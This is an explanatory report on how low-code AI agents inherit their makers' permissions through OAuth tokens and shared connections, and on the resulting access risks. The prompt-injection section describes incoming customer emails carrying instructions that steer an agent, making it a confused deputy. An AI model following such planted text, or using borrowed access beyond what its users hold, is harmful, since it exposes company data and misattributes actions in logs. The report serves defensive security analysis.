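# Permission inheritance in AI agents that employees build with low-code tools

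## How employees build AI agents and where the agents get their access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides the next step of a task and carries it out with software tools, for example by searching a folder, looking up a customer or sending an email. Building one used to take a programmer, but many companies now give employees low-code platforms, which let them build software or agents through forms, menus and plain-language instructions, with little or no programming. Examples include Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Google's Workspace Studio and the workspace agents feature in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

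An agent that handles company data needs permission to access it. The easiest source is the maker, the person who builds and configures the agent, because the maker already has a work account with access to email, files and databases. In permission inheritance, the maker signs in once, the platform stores proof of the approval, and the agent can then act with the maker's access. The end user, who runs or chats with the agent, may be someone else with less access than the maker.

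Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for monitoring them, since the system launched in May 2026. Agent 365 also covers agents from outside Microsoft, and the total is weak evidence of who built them. Some employees do build agents without engineering support. In OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling describes a sales consultant there who did so. The agent researches accounts, summarizes recorded sales calls and posts briefs to the team's chat channel, work that had taken each sales representative five or six hours a week. This example is a customer's praise in a product launch, so it shows that such a project can succeed but not how often one does.

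### One agent, from description to publication

A support worker who wants an agent to handle routine customer emails starts in Copilot Studio by typing what it should do: read each incoming message, look up the customer's order and write a reply. This description can be up to 1,024 characters long, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*. A language model uses it to generate the agent's name and instructions, and suggests tools, knowledge sources (documents or sites the agent can consult) and triggers (events that start it), which the worker can accept or ignore. The process in ChatGPT is much the same, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, except that the worker also reviews a draft plan before ChatGPT turns it into an agent.

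So far the agent has instructions but no access to the mailbox, so the worker adds connectors. A connector is a ready-made link that lets an agent read from or act in another system, such as email or a customer database. Microsoft's *Connect and authenticate to data sources* describes connectors as wrappers around an API, the interface through which programs send requests to one another. The worker picks "mail" and "customer database" from a menu and doesn't need to know about the API.

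The worker then signs in to the data source, which is a separate step from logging in to the low-code platform, even when both use the same account. Signing in to the mailbox turns the connector into a connection, which is a connector joined to a particular account by a stored sign-in. At about this stage, the worker also chooses whose account the agent will use when colleagues run it, which may be the maker's, the end user's or a separate one. Our support worker chooses the maker's, so that nobody else has to sign in.

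OpenAI's help page recommends a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and advises against a personal account "unless you understand the risks". This would be difficult for a support worker, who would need to know everything the account can open, including old shared folders and databases they have never had reason to look at.

The worker now tests the agent with a sample question, sees it find the right order, changes the wording of the instructions and tries again. During these tests the worker is both the maker and the end user, so the agent gives the same answer whether it uses the maker's account or the end user's. The worker therefore cannot learn from a successful test what a colleague with less access could get out of the agent.

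Finally, the worker presses Publish, confirms, and sends colleagues the link. Administrators can restrict who may build and share agents, but neither Microsoft's sequence nor OpenAI's includes a review by a second person.

### What the platform keeps after the sign-in

Cloud services commonly handle this kind of sign-in through a standard called OAuth 2.0, which was created to stop people from giving their passwords to outside programs. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with that practice. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed. The owner could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too.

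OAuth puts an authorization server between the program and the data. For the support worker's mailbox, the usual version runs like this:

1. The platform sends the worker's browser to the mail provider's sign-in page.
2. The worker signs in there and approves the access that the platform has requested. The password goes to the provider and never reaches the platform.
3. The provider returns a code, which the platform exchanges for an access token.
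4. Whenever the agent reads or sends mail, the platform presents the token. The mail server checks it and serves the request.

An access token is a string of characters that represents the worker's approval. It expires after a set time and includes one or more scopes, which limit the kinds of operation it allows. For example, a scope might allow reading mail but not deleting it.

Google, for example, lists the scopes behind every step that a maker can add to an automation in Workspace Studio. Drafting a reply in Gmail requires a scope for reading and one for composing, while archiving a message requires a scope for modifying the mailbox. Google calls this a least-privileged model, after the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the access its task needs.

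Scopes only partly limit an agent's access to what its task requires. The read-only Gmail scope prevents deletion but covers the whole mailbox, so an automation meant for delivery complaints can also read a message from the personnel department. Google's AI steps, such as the one that summarizes a text, use the general scope for Google Drive, together with scopes for documents, spreadsheets and search. The steps may well need all of these scopes to run on any file a maker might choose, but summarizing one file requires much less access.

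An agent's access also depends on the permissions of the account it uses. If the support worker can open every customer's record, a token issued in the worker's name can generally open every record too, within its scopes. Giving the agent narrow instructions doesn't change this. Microsoft's *Connecting and authenticating to data sources* gives a similar example from ordinary business apps. A company keeps a list of names and salaries, and someone builds an app that displays only the names. A user who has permission to view the whole list and to build apps can make another app that displays the salaries, because the first app didn't change the permissions on the list. In the same way, telling an agent to discuss only delivery dates narrows its task but doesn't change what its token can open. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) doesn't include the maker's instructions when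 it lists what sets the practical boundary on an agent's data: the permissions in the source system, the scopes, the connectors and actions that administrators have enabled, and the choice of account.

An agent can keep working for months after its first access token expires because the platform also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking the worker again. Microsoft gives refresh tokens a default lifetime of 90 days for most applications and issues a new one at each use, so an agent that runs every week may never need another sign-in. Google's automations also continue in the background after a single authorization, even while the maker is signed out.

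Ending this access can take more than a new password. According to Microsoft's table of events that cancel a refresh token, a token held by a "confidential client", roughly a program that runs on a server and can keep a secret, stays valid when the user's password expires or the user changes it. The token is canceled if the user or an administrator revokes it, but an administrator's password reset cancels it only from some of Microsoft's control panels. A worker who changes a password after a scare could reasonably believe that all access has ended while a connection of this type still works.

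Microsoft writes in its guidance on user sign-in that Copilot Studio stores no credentials. A separate credentials service in Power Platform, the family of low-code products that includes Copilot Studio, stores and manages them. Microsoft illustrates its consent rules with a flow, an automation built in its older tool Power Automate. If the person running the flow supplies the connection, the consent ties together the connection, the flow and that user. If the person who built the flow supplies it, the consent covers only the connection and the flow, not the person running it.

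### Why low-code tools borrow a person's identity

Traditional corporate software often has its own account. Low-code tools departed from this practice some years before they included agents. *AI Has Your Business Data* (Bargury, 2023) gives the clearest explanation of why, though it is now dated. It was written in the month when Microsoft added an AI assistant to Power Apps, its low-code tool for business applications.

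Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect, argues that if every employee of a large company built applications, the biggest obstacle apart from skill would be identity and access. Someone would have to create an account for each application and grant it the right permissions. That requires approval, which raises questions and may lead to a security review. No company would reach tens of thousands of applications that way, so the platforms compromised and let applications impersonate their users. Because the employees already had permission, nobody had to request it for the applications.

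According to Bargury, low-code tools undermined the company's whole system of permissions. Makers could embed their own identity in an application and let colleagues build further applications on it, which Bargury calls "credentials-sharing-as-a-service". When several people act through one account, the company cannot easily tell them apart. An application could also connect a work account to a private one and copy data between them on the platform's own servers, where leak-detection tools could not detect the transfer.

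Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security products for this problem, and the article offers no count to support its statement that applications "mostly" impersonate users. But Microsoft's documentation supports Bargury's account of the mechanism. Microsoft acknowledges that, before January 2024, end users of a Power Apps application could build new applications with a connection its maker had shared, although they couldn't see the password. New shared connections now pass through a proxy that accepts only the actions in the published application, and makers of older applications have to republish them to get the same protection. The approval problem has also changed, because Copilot Studio began to offer agents their own accounts in October 2026 (Moore, 2026, *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*). The 2023 article is therefore better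 evidence of how the practice began than of what every platform does today.

An application that inherits its user's permissions can do only what that user could have done by hand. Bargury (2024), in *Citizen Development Moves Too Fast for Its Own Good*, accepts in theory that this borrowed identity creates no new access. But people also use judgment when they exercise their access, and an automation does not. An employee about to send a confidential financial report to an outside adviser may reconsider, while an automation with the same permissions that copies files to the adviser every night will send the report along with the rest.

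The reply holds for an automation that only one person uses. Once colleagues can run the application too, the original argument also fails on its own terms, because those colleagues may use it to get things they could not have got by hand.

### What a language model adds to an automation

Bargury's nightly copying job is at least predictable. Its maker fixed the folder and the recipient in advance, and anyone who opens the automation can read what it will do. The support worker could have built an automation of this older kind to handle messages with an order number in the subject line. It would look up the order, fill in a standard letter and send it to the address on file. It might run on the worker's account with the same access as the agent, but it would use only a small part of that access because its fixed steps require nothing more.

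According to Microsoft's comparison of Copilot Studio's two modes, an agent in the newer "generative" mode can choose which actions to call while it runs, whereas in the older mode it could call an action only where the maker had explicitly placed it in a conversation script. In the newer mode, according to another Microsoft guide, a language model acts as planner. It breaks a message or event into steps, picks a tool for each step, and decides the order of the steps and what data passes between them. It picks tools largely by how well their names and descriptions match the request, so a tool with a vague name may go unused, or the planner may call the wrong one.

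The model also chooses the inputs for each tool, such as the recipient, subject and text of an email. In a conversation, according to Microsoft, the planner draws these inputs from the last ten turns and asks the user for whatever is missing. When an event starts the agent, the planner uses the data that came with the event and the maker's instructions. For the support worker's agent, that data is the customer's email, so which record the agent opens, whom it writes to and what it says can all depend on a text that the worker has never seen.

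The maker keeps some control. An agent can use only the tools that the maker has configured, and Microsoft advises makers against leaving every decision to the model. For payments, deletions and other irreversible steps, it recommends fixed rules that the planner cannot override. A support worker could follow that advice by sending the agent's drafts by hand. But the maker has to add such limits deliberately, whereas they were part of the fixed automation's design.

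Because the agent acts on what it reads, it is also open to prompt injection, in which text makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a document, rather than in a message from the person using the agent. A language model receives both the agent maker's instructions and a customer's complaint as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Microsoft has built filters that look for malicious instructions in what users type, the data that triggers an agent, the results that tools return and the documents an agent consults. Incoming mail triggers the support worker's agent, and anyone who knows the support address can send some.

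## Whose permissions the agent uses

The harm that a malicious email or a curious colleague can do through the support worker's agent depends largely on which account its tools sign in with. With maker credentials, the tools sign in as the person who built the agent, no matter who is using it. With end-user credentials, they sign in as the person using it. The agent can also have its own account, usually a service account. Makers choose the account separately for each tool or connected app, within limits that differ by product, so one agent can read a database as its maker and send email as its user.

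*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes only two ways an agent gets authority: through delegation from its user, or through an identity of its own. These cover a coding assistant that one programmer sets up and uses. In a low-code tool, however, the delegation may come from a maker who built the agent months ago for other people to use, so the maker's account needs separate treatment. In both of the paper's cases, Parkinson and colleagues note, the extent of the agent's authority is not visible to the language model that plans its steps.

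### One request through three accounts

Suppose the support worker has shared the agent, and a colleague from the delivery team asks it for a customer's refund history. The support worker can open refund histories in the customer database, but the colleague can't. The request starts the same way under every setting. The platform identifies the colleague from their login, and the model picks the lookup tool and fills in the customer's number. The platform then needs a credential that the database will accept.

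With maker credentials, the agent uses the token from the support worker's original sign-in. The database checks that the token is valid, that its scopes allow reading and that the support worker may open refund histories. All three checks pass, so the agent receives the history and shows it to the colleague. The platform has checked that the colleague may use the agent, but neither system has checked that the colleague may see the refunds. The database's log records the support worker as the person who read the record, even if the support worker was away at the time.

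The nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) gives similar examples in *LCNC-SEC-01*, an entry in its list of common security risks in low-code software. In one, ten people use an automation that updates a database through an administrator's account, so the log records every update as the administrator's. In another, a sales app credits every sale to its developer. OWASP presents these as illustrations rather than actual incidents.

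With end-user credentials, the platform looks for the delivery colleague's own sign-in to the database. If it finds none, the agent shows the colleague a login card or link, according to Microsoft. The database then checks the colleague's rights. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* explains that the call fails unless the app has the right scope and the user has sufficient rights to the data. The colleague has no right to refund histories, so the database rejects the request. Any log entry correctly names the colleague, but it may not show that an agent was involved. AdminDroid, which sells administration software for Microsoft 365, says such actions appear as ordinary user activity.

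If the agent has its own account, the database checks what an administrator has allowed that account to do. If the account has access to orders but not refunds, the database refuses a request for refunds whether it comes from the delivery colleague or the support worker. Once the account has access to refunds, the agent can retrieve them for both. The log records the agent's account but not the person who made the request.

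The platform's logs may supply what the database's log lacks. OpenAI lets customers export logs of each call that an agent makes to a connected app, along with traces of every run. An investigator with both sets of logs could match them by time, but someone with only the database's log could not. This difficulty seems common. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), a summary of a survey, 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish the actions of AI agents from those of people. The alliance ran the survey with Aembit, a company that sells identity management for software. Tokens that name both the person and the agent would put both names in one log entry.

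### Effective access as a calculation

The three accounts can be compared using letters that each stand for a set of operations. An operation is one action on one kind of data, such as reading refund histories.

- M is everything the maker's account may do.
- U is everything the end user's account may do.
- A is everything the agent's own account may do.
- S is everything the token's scopes allow.
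- T is everything the agent's tools can do.

An agent's effective access, meaning everything it can read or do, is whatever the account it uses, its scopes and its tools all allow. That account is the maker's if the agent runs with maker credentials, the end user's if it runs with end-user credentials, or the agent's own if it has one and runs with that.

The U∩S part is standard. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* draws what the user may do and what the application may do as two overlapping circles, and calls the overlap the effective permission. If an administrator lets an application update every employee's profile, users who lack that right themselves still can't use the application to update one another's profiles. Adding T accounts for the agent's tools, since an agent can't issue a refund without a tool that issues refunds.

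Under maker credentials, an end user gains (M∩S∩T) minus U, which is everything the agent can do with the maker's account that the user couldn't already do. The following table applies this to the support worker's agent, with invented permissions.

| Operation | Support worker (M) | Delivery colleague (U) | Agent's account (A) | Scopes (S) | Tools (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
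| Read refund histories | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Issue refunds | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Read complaints about staff | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Read drivers' schedules | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

With maker credentials, the delivery colleague can use the agent to read orders, which they could already read, and refund histories, which they couldn't. The support worker's account also allows refunds and access to staff complaints, but the scopes block the first and the agent has no tool for the second. With end-user credentials, the colleague can use the agent to read orders and drivers' schedules, both of which they could already read. End-user credentials never add to a user's access, whatever the agent, because U∩S∩T contains nothing outside U. With the agent's own account, the colleague can use it to read only orders.

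Different people control these sets, often with other purposes in mind. M has usually built up over the years to suit the maker's whole job. The maker picks T for the agent, while the platform's standard requests largely determine S. Parkinson and colleagues show how far the resulting access can exceed what a task needs. A coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in "repositories", may use an older type of token whose scope covers every repository its user can reach. It can then use about 40 tools in all of them, 16 of which can make changes. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools and a token limited to reading that repository. Some of the excess access comes from not knowing what the next task will be, since the user might then ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

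The notation also simplifies some things. If an agent has several connections, its effective access is the union of its access through each one, because a scope on the mailbox token does nothing in the database. The sets don't show when permissions are dangerous together. Reading private records and sending email may each be acceptable, but an agent that can do both can send the records out. Finally, T has to include everything a tool can return, which may be more than its settings suggest. OpenAI lets makers restrict what an agent may ask a connected app to do, but says this doesn't filter what the app returns. For example, a rule against searching email for the word "confidential" won't stop a permitted search for something else from returning an email that contains it.

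### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in that directory, which also contained the billing records. A user found out the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

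Hardy rejects several obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to put their output there. It could refuse to touch the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own permission, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

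Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it, so could not give one to the compiler.

The delivery colleague's request resembles the one at Tymshare. The colleague supplies a customer number, the permission to open the record comes from the support worker, and the database checks only the permission. Maker credentials can therefore create a confused deputy whenever (M∩S∩T) minus U is not empty. The same can happen when the agent has its own account. OWASP's *Top 10 Risk for Citizen Development*, a newer list that covers AI agents, gives the example of an administrator who connects an application to the company's source code through a service account with access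 to every repository. Any employee can then use the application to reach repositories that are closed to them.

End-user credentials prevent this, but they also let the maker take advantage of the user, because the agent carries out the maker's instructions with the user's authority. In another of OWASP's examples, a developer shares an application with an administrator. The application does its stated job but also uses the administrator's identity to raise the developer's privileges. The maker can gain the permissions in (U∩S∩T) minus M this way, a set that is largest when the user has extensive permissions.

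Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy, whichever of the three accounts it uses. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat it as a variant of Hardy's problem in which the agent follows untrusted content using a human user's authority, in their review of 89 sources, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A stranger who emails the support address has no rights in the company's systems, so anything the agent does there on the stranger's instructions is something the stranger could not have done alone. End-user credentials limit what employees can get from one another's agents, but an outsider can still misuse whatever access the current user has.

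Hardy's term "confused deputy" doesn't fit maker credentials perfectly. The compiler in his example had both its own authority and the user's, and mixed them up. An agent that accesses the database only with its maker's credentials never receives the user's authority there, so it can't mix up the two and is working as the maker configured it.

A maker may want colleagues to use the maker's access, whereas nobody at Tymshare wanted users to overwrite the bills. In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, a question on a Microsoft forum, Duffy (2026) describes an agent connected to ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests. Duffy had read-only access, and the rest of the team had no ServiceNow connection and weren't going to get one. A few weeks earlier, Copilot Studio had warned that publishing the agent would use Duffy's credentials, which was what Duffy wanted. Then the option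 seemed to disappear, and the agent started asking colleagues to sign in. Duffy wanted the agent solely for the operations in (M∩S∩T) minus U.

The notation measures this extra access but can't show whether anyone intended it. Even access the maker meant to share may not be acceptable, because the company granted it for the maker's own work and whoever is responsible for the data may not want it passed on. A maker who means to share one kind of lookup may also share more, because the model selects which tool to use and what to look up. It seems most accurate to reserve "confused deputy" for access that the maker or the data's owner did not mean to share.

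### When nobody is there to sign in

An unattended agent, which starts on a schedule or when an event occurs, can't ask anyone to sign in. If a customer's complaint triggers the agent at night, no employee is there to sign in, and the customer has no account in the company's database. Microsoft distinguishes between delegated permissions, which require a user to sign in, and application permissions, which a program uses under its own identity. Microsoft warns that if a Copilot Studio administrator turns off maker credentials, every tool call needs a live user sign-in, and agents that run on schedules or in the background fail.

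A stored refresh token outlasts the sign-in, but the platform would still need a way to choose whose token to use when no employee made the request, as with a customer's email or a scheduled run. The obvious choice is the token of the person who set up the agent, which brings back maker credentials. This matters less if the maker is the only person who receives the results. For example, an agent that summarizes its maker's calendar each morning gives no colleague extra access.

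According to OpenAI, a workspace agent in Slack usually relies on shared connections because Slack can't pause a run while each user signs in. The agent then uses the same accounts for everyone who uses it in a channel.

*Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide, advises makers to always use maker credentials for unattended agents and to treat them "like service accounts", with few privileges and regular monitoring. In its example, an agent answers emails about holiday plans. The maker enables the tools for sending and replying and disables those for listing and reading messages, so that a malicious email can't get the agent to search the mailbox. The agent can still answer because the trigger supplies the incoming message. The advice is useful, but it reduces T without changing M, so if someone later re-enables the reading tools, the agent can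 search the maker's mailbox again.

### When an account really belongs to the agent

An agent with its own account can run unattended without using anyone's identity. Microsoft gives automation and backup as typical uses of this kind of access. Because the account doesn't belong to a person, an administrator can choose its permissions to suit one task and later shut it down without locking an employee out of their work.

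In ChatGPT, an "agent-owned account" can be the maker's own account, despite its label. It is a shared connection, and a maker can set one up by signing in with a personal account. The agent then has the maker's permissions, so colleagues gain the same access as they would under maker credentials, and requests reach the target system under the maker's account. OpenAI warns administrators that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator".

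A true service account can also have too much access. According to Microsoft, an application with the permission Files.Read.All can read any file in the organization when it runs without a signed-in user. When a user is signed in, it can open only the files that person can. Replacing a maker's account with this kind of service account would therefore expand the agent's access from one employee's files to everyone's. Only two kinds of senior administrator can approve such a permission, which ensures that someone reviews it but also brings back the approval work that low-code platforms avoided by using employees' identities.

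Dedicated accounts have been slow to catch on. In *Credential Sharing as a Service* (2022), Bargury wrote that makers could give low-code applications their own identities but that few did. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey four years later, only 18% of respondents said they based an AI agent's access on the agent's own permissions. Respondents more often used predefined rules, the requester's permissions or a shared account. The survey covered AI agents in general, so it doesn't measure how many low-code agents use their maker's account.

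### How OWASP classifies the problem

OWASP's 2022 low-code list comes closest to describing maker credentials. It ranks Account Impersonation first and Authorization Misuse second. Account Impersonation covers applications that contain a maker's or shared identity, so everyone who uses the application acts under that identity. Authorization Misuse, as described in OWASP's newer citizen-development list, covers connections that have overly broad scopes, or that stay active and spread to other uses. In the notation, Account Impersonation mainly means using M where U was appropriate, and Authorization Misuse mainly concerns the size and lifetime of S.

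The newer list puts these entries second and third, after Blind Trust, which means accepting an automated system's output uncritically. The list now covers AI agents too, but its main example of Account Impersonation is the same as in the older list. In that example, people query a database under a developer's name.

OWASP (2025) published a separate list for AI agents in December 2025. The entry closest to maker-permission inheritance is ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the work, summarize it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes confused deputies and the inheritance of privileges without limits. Its example of inheritance is a highly privileged "manager" that passes all its access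 to a worker with a narrow task, not a human maker who lends an account to an agent. *Maker-Identity Inheritance in Low-Code Agents*, by another vendor, Pillar Security, does cover the human case. It describes an employee who unintentionally performs administrator-level operations through an agent that an administrator built, and classifies this under both ASI03 and Excessive Agency.

Excessive Agency comes from OWASP's list of risks for applications that use language models. It ranked sixth in the 2025 edition and third in the 2026 edition, for which OWASP compared experts' rankings with data on thousands of incidents. Bargury, whose company supports the project, called it the risk on which the experts' rankings and the incident data match most clearly. But the category is much wider than maker credentials, so its rank can't be used to tell how often they cause harm. Infosecurity Magazine's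 *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy as its main causes. Functionality corresponds to T, and permissions correspond to the account and S. Autonomy has no equivalent in the notation, because it concerns whether anyone must approve an operation that the agent can perform.

In place of the maker's account, the low-code and citizen-development lists recommend a dedicated service account for a shared application. The 2026 list for language models, according to the security firm Citadelo, recommends running tools with the user's permissions and not the agent's. With a dedicated account, the agent no longer acts in the maker's name, but users can still exceed their own rights if the account has more access than they do. Using the user's permissions prevents that, but only works when a user is there to sign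 in. The support worker's agent should therefore probably use end-user credentials when colleagues chat with it and a service account with narrow access when it answers customers' emails on its own.

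## What changes when an agent is shared, published or abandoned

Once the support worker shares an agent that uses maker credentials, every colleague who can run it may gain extra access, as the delivery colleague did. The total extra access therefore depends on how many people can run the agent as well as on the maker's permissions.

### One maker and 500 colleagues

Suppose a maker can read 40 of a company's document sites and builds an agent that answers questions from them. The maker shares the agent with 500 colleagues, who can each read 6 of those 40 sites. The agent's scopes and tools let it read any site that its account can open. If the agent has a dedicated account, that account can open only 2 sites.

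The excess access is the number of sites that a colleague can read only through the agent. Multiplying it by 500 gives the number of new person-site pairs.

| Account the agent uses | Sites each colleague can reach through the agent | Excess for each colleague | Excess for all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's | 40 | 40 − 6 = 34 | 34 × 500 = 17,000 |
| The colleague's own | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A dedicated account | 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1,000 |

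The result for the dedicated account depends on which 2 sites it can open. It ranges from no new combinations, if every colleague can already read both sites, to 1,000, if no colleague can read either. The figure for the maker's account would be higher if some of the colleagues' 6 sites were outside the maker's 40, and would reach 40 × 500, or 20,000, if there were no overlap.

An administrator would have to add 500 people to 34 sites to create the same access without the agent, and the people responsible for those sites would probably object. The maker can do it by sharing one agent. The total overstates the harm in one respect, because it measures what colleagues could read, not what they do read. It also counts a payroll site and a site of canteen menus equally.

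End-user credentials avoid the excess access but make the agent less useful to people who have little access themselves. Microsoft says that agents shared through its Microsoft 365 Copilot app leave out information from sources the user isn't allowed to see, so a colleague who asks about something on one of the other 34 sites wouldn't get the answer. If the maker wants everyone to consult two of those restricted sites, a dedicated account can provide access to just those two, while the maker's account would also expose 32 sites that nobody meant to share.

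The total can also grow after the maker has finished, even if nobody edits the agent. In ChatGPT, an owner can share an agent with a group, and OpenAI says anyone who later joins the group gets the agent automatically. In the example, each new member would add 34 combinations. If the maker joined a project and gained access to its site, that would add another 500.

Broad sharing also increases the agent's blast radius, meaning the data and actions exposed if someone misuses or compromises it. Microsoft warns that an attacker with minimal access could use a widely shared agent as an entry point. In the example, an attacker who took over any of the 500 colleagues' accounts could reach 40 sites instead of 6.

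### Sharing a running agent or a copy of it

Low-code platforms use "share" to mean two things. In Copilot Studio and ChatGPT, colleagues who receive a shared agent all use the same one, with the connections its maker chose. In Google Workspace Studio, someone who opens a shared link gets their own copy of the flow, Google's name for an automation. The copy doesn't come with the maker's access to files. Google says recipients see only the Workspace content they can already open, so the excess in the example would have been zero if the maker had shared 500 copies.

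A copied flow can still reveal what its maker put into it. Google's *Allow people to share flows in Workspace Studio* lists text, email addresses and links to Drive files among the contents that carry over. A link to a restricted file won't open for a colleague who lacks permission. But if the maker pasted a paragraph from that file into a step, everyone who copies the flow can read the paragraph.

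A copied flow can also send a colleague's data to the wrong person if it still contains the maker's email addresses. Suppose a maker's flow summarizes incoming complaints and emails the summary to the maker's manager. A colleague who copies the flow and turns it on without changing the address will send summaries of their own mail to that manager. This was less likely when Workspace Studio launched, because it could draft an email but not send one. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced in August that flows could now carry out such actions themselves. Administrators can require a person's confirmation before a flow shares data outside the company, but that requirement wouldn't apply here because the manager's address is inside the company.

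Sharing a running agent can also reveal the instructions its maker wrote. According to OpenAI, even colleagues who have permission only to chat with a ChatGPT agent can view its instructions and tools. A maker who pastes confidential text into the instructions therefore discloses it to those colleagues, whichever account the agent uses.

The main advantage of sharing a running agent instead of copies is that its maker can correct or withdraw it for everyone at once. If a Google user stops sharing a flow, no one else can copy it, but people who already have a copy can keep using it. Microsoft's *Share a cloud flow* describes a similar option in Power Automate, which sends colleagues the structure of a flow without its connections and can't be undone. If an agent has been copied 500 times and its maker finds a mistake in the instructions, 500 people may need to fix it. Copying suits a simple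 personal automation better than an agent whose instructions often change.

### Why makers end up lending their accounts

An agent that works for its maker may fail for everyone else. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* says this happens when connections to outside services are tied to each user's identity. It suggests three remedies: an account for the agent, a shared connection that doesn't belong to one person, or a separate sign-in for each user. The first two may need an administrator's help, and the third doesn't work for colleagues who have no account with the outside service.

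Switching to maker credentials is quicker. Duffy, whose colleagues had no access to ServiceNow, solved the problem in January 2026 by changing the tool's "credentials to use" setting to the maker's. A coworker who had already had the same problem pointed out the setting, and Duffy complained that the official answer on Microsoft's forum had been wrong. Makers have an incentive to choose this setting because it gets rid of the error for colleagues, but it also gives those colleagues the maker's access. A single forum thread can't show how often this happens.

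When a maker publishes an agent, Copilot Studio warns that anyone the maker shares it with "can use the original author's credentials" to get information or complete a task. Pentyala (2025), a tutorial on a personal blog, reproduces the message. The tutorial's agent asks people to fill in a registration form and uses the maker's connection to add one record to a database. If the agent has no other tools, its users gain only the ability to register. A maker whose account could open 40 sites would see the same warning, with no list of those sites.

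*Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026), a Microsoft roadmap entry from July, describes a stricter check that would prevent people from sharing agents and flows that rely on maker credentials. Microsoft was still developing it and planned to release it generally in September 2026. The check would have prevented Duffy's agent from being shared, so the company would have had to decide whether the team should have access to ServiceNow.

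### Publishing to Slack or without a sign-in

Where colleagues use an agent can determine which account it uses. In ChatGPT, an agent can ask each person to sign in to an app, but OpenAI requires the maker to make every app connection shared before the agent will work in Slack. If the maker in the example used end-user credentials in ChatGPT and then published the agent to Slack with a personal account, the excess would rise from 0 to 34 sites for each colleague in the channel.

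OpenAI advises makers who use their own accounts for these connections to choose a trusted channel with only company employees, and to limit what the connection can do. Anyone in the channel can then use the agent. Makers can also choose whether the agent responds to every message there or only when someone mentions it. If it responds to every message, a person could trigger a lookup through the maker's account without meaning to use the agent.

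An agent that requires no sign-in has an even less certain audience. New Copilot Studio agents require sign-in by default, but Microsoft says makers can select "No authentication" unless an administrator blocks it. Anyone with the link can then chat with the agent. Even if the maker sends the link only to colleagues, they can forward it.

According to Microsoft's configuration guide, an agent without authentication can access only public information, but Microsoft's security researchers warn that such an agent's actions and knowledge sources may reveal internal information. The two probably differ because the guide describes access that depends on the user's identity. A tool with maker credentials doesn't need that identity, so it can work even for an anonymous visitor. That visitor has no access of their own to the company's sites, so all 40 sites the maker can access would count as excess.

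### What co-editors can do with the owner's connections

An end user can use only the tools an agent already has, but a co-editor may be able to add more. Microsoft's *Share by using co-ownership* explains that all owners of a Power Automate flow can add steps and use the flow's existing connections, though only within that flow. The new steps run under the account of whoever made the connection.

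Co-owners can't change the credentials behind another owner's connection, but they can add steps that use it. If a flow reads one folder through that connection, a co-owner could add a step that reads a different folder. In the earlier notation, a co-editor can expand T, the set of things the agent's tools can do. The co-editor's potential gain is therefore closer to (M∩S) minus U, everything the maker's account and the scopes allow that the co-editor couldn't do alone. The only other limit is the operations the connector offers.

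Co-owners can be hard to keep track of. In Power Automate, an owner can add a person, a group or a SharePoint list as a co-owner of a flow, and everyone who can edit the list can then edit the flow. Someone who gives a colleague edit access to the list so that they can update its entries may not know that this also makes the colleague a co-owner of the flow.

Microsoft recommends "run-only" access for people who need to start a flow but not change it. The owner separately chooses whether run-only users supply their own connections or use the one already in the flow. In the second case, they still act through the owner's account, but only within the steps the owner built.

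n8n, an automation tool that also supports AI agents, has a rule that falls between these. According to n8n's *Share with others*, editors can use all the credentials in a shared workflow, including ones that nobody has explicitly shared with them. But they can't edit the steps that use those unshared credentials. This stops an editor from changing a step that reads one folder so that it reads another. Editors can still change the other steps, including any that supply the protected step with its input, so the protection is probably incomplete.

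Co-authors in Copilot Studio can edit, share and publish an agent but not delete it. Makers can give these rights only to individuals. ChatGPT lets owners give editing rights to whole groups, but editors can't appoint other editors or change who in the company can find the agent. OpenAI also restricts which of the owner's app accounts editors can attach. While an agent is active in Slack, only its owner can add or update its apps, so an editor can't connect a new data source for everyone in the channel.

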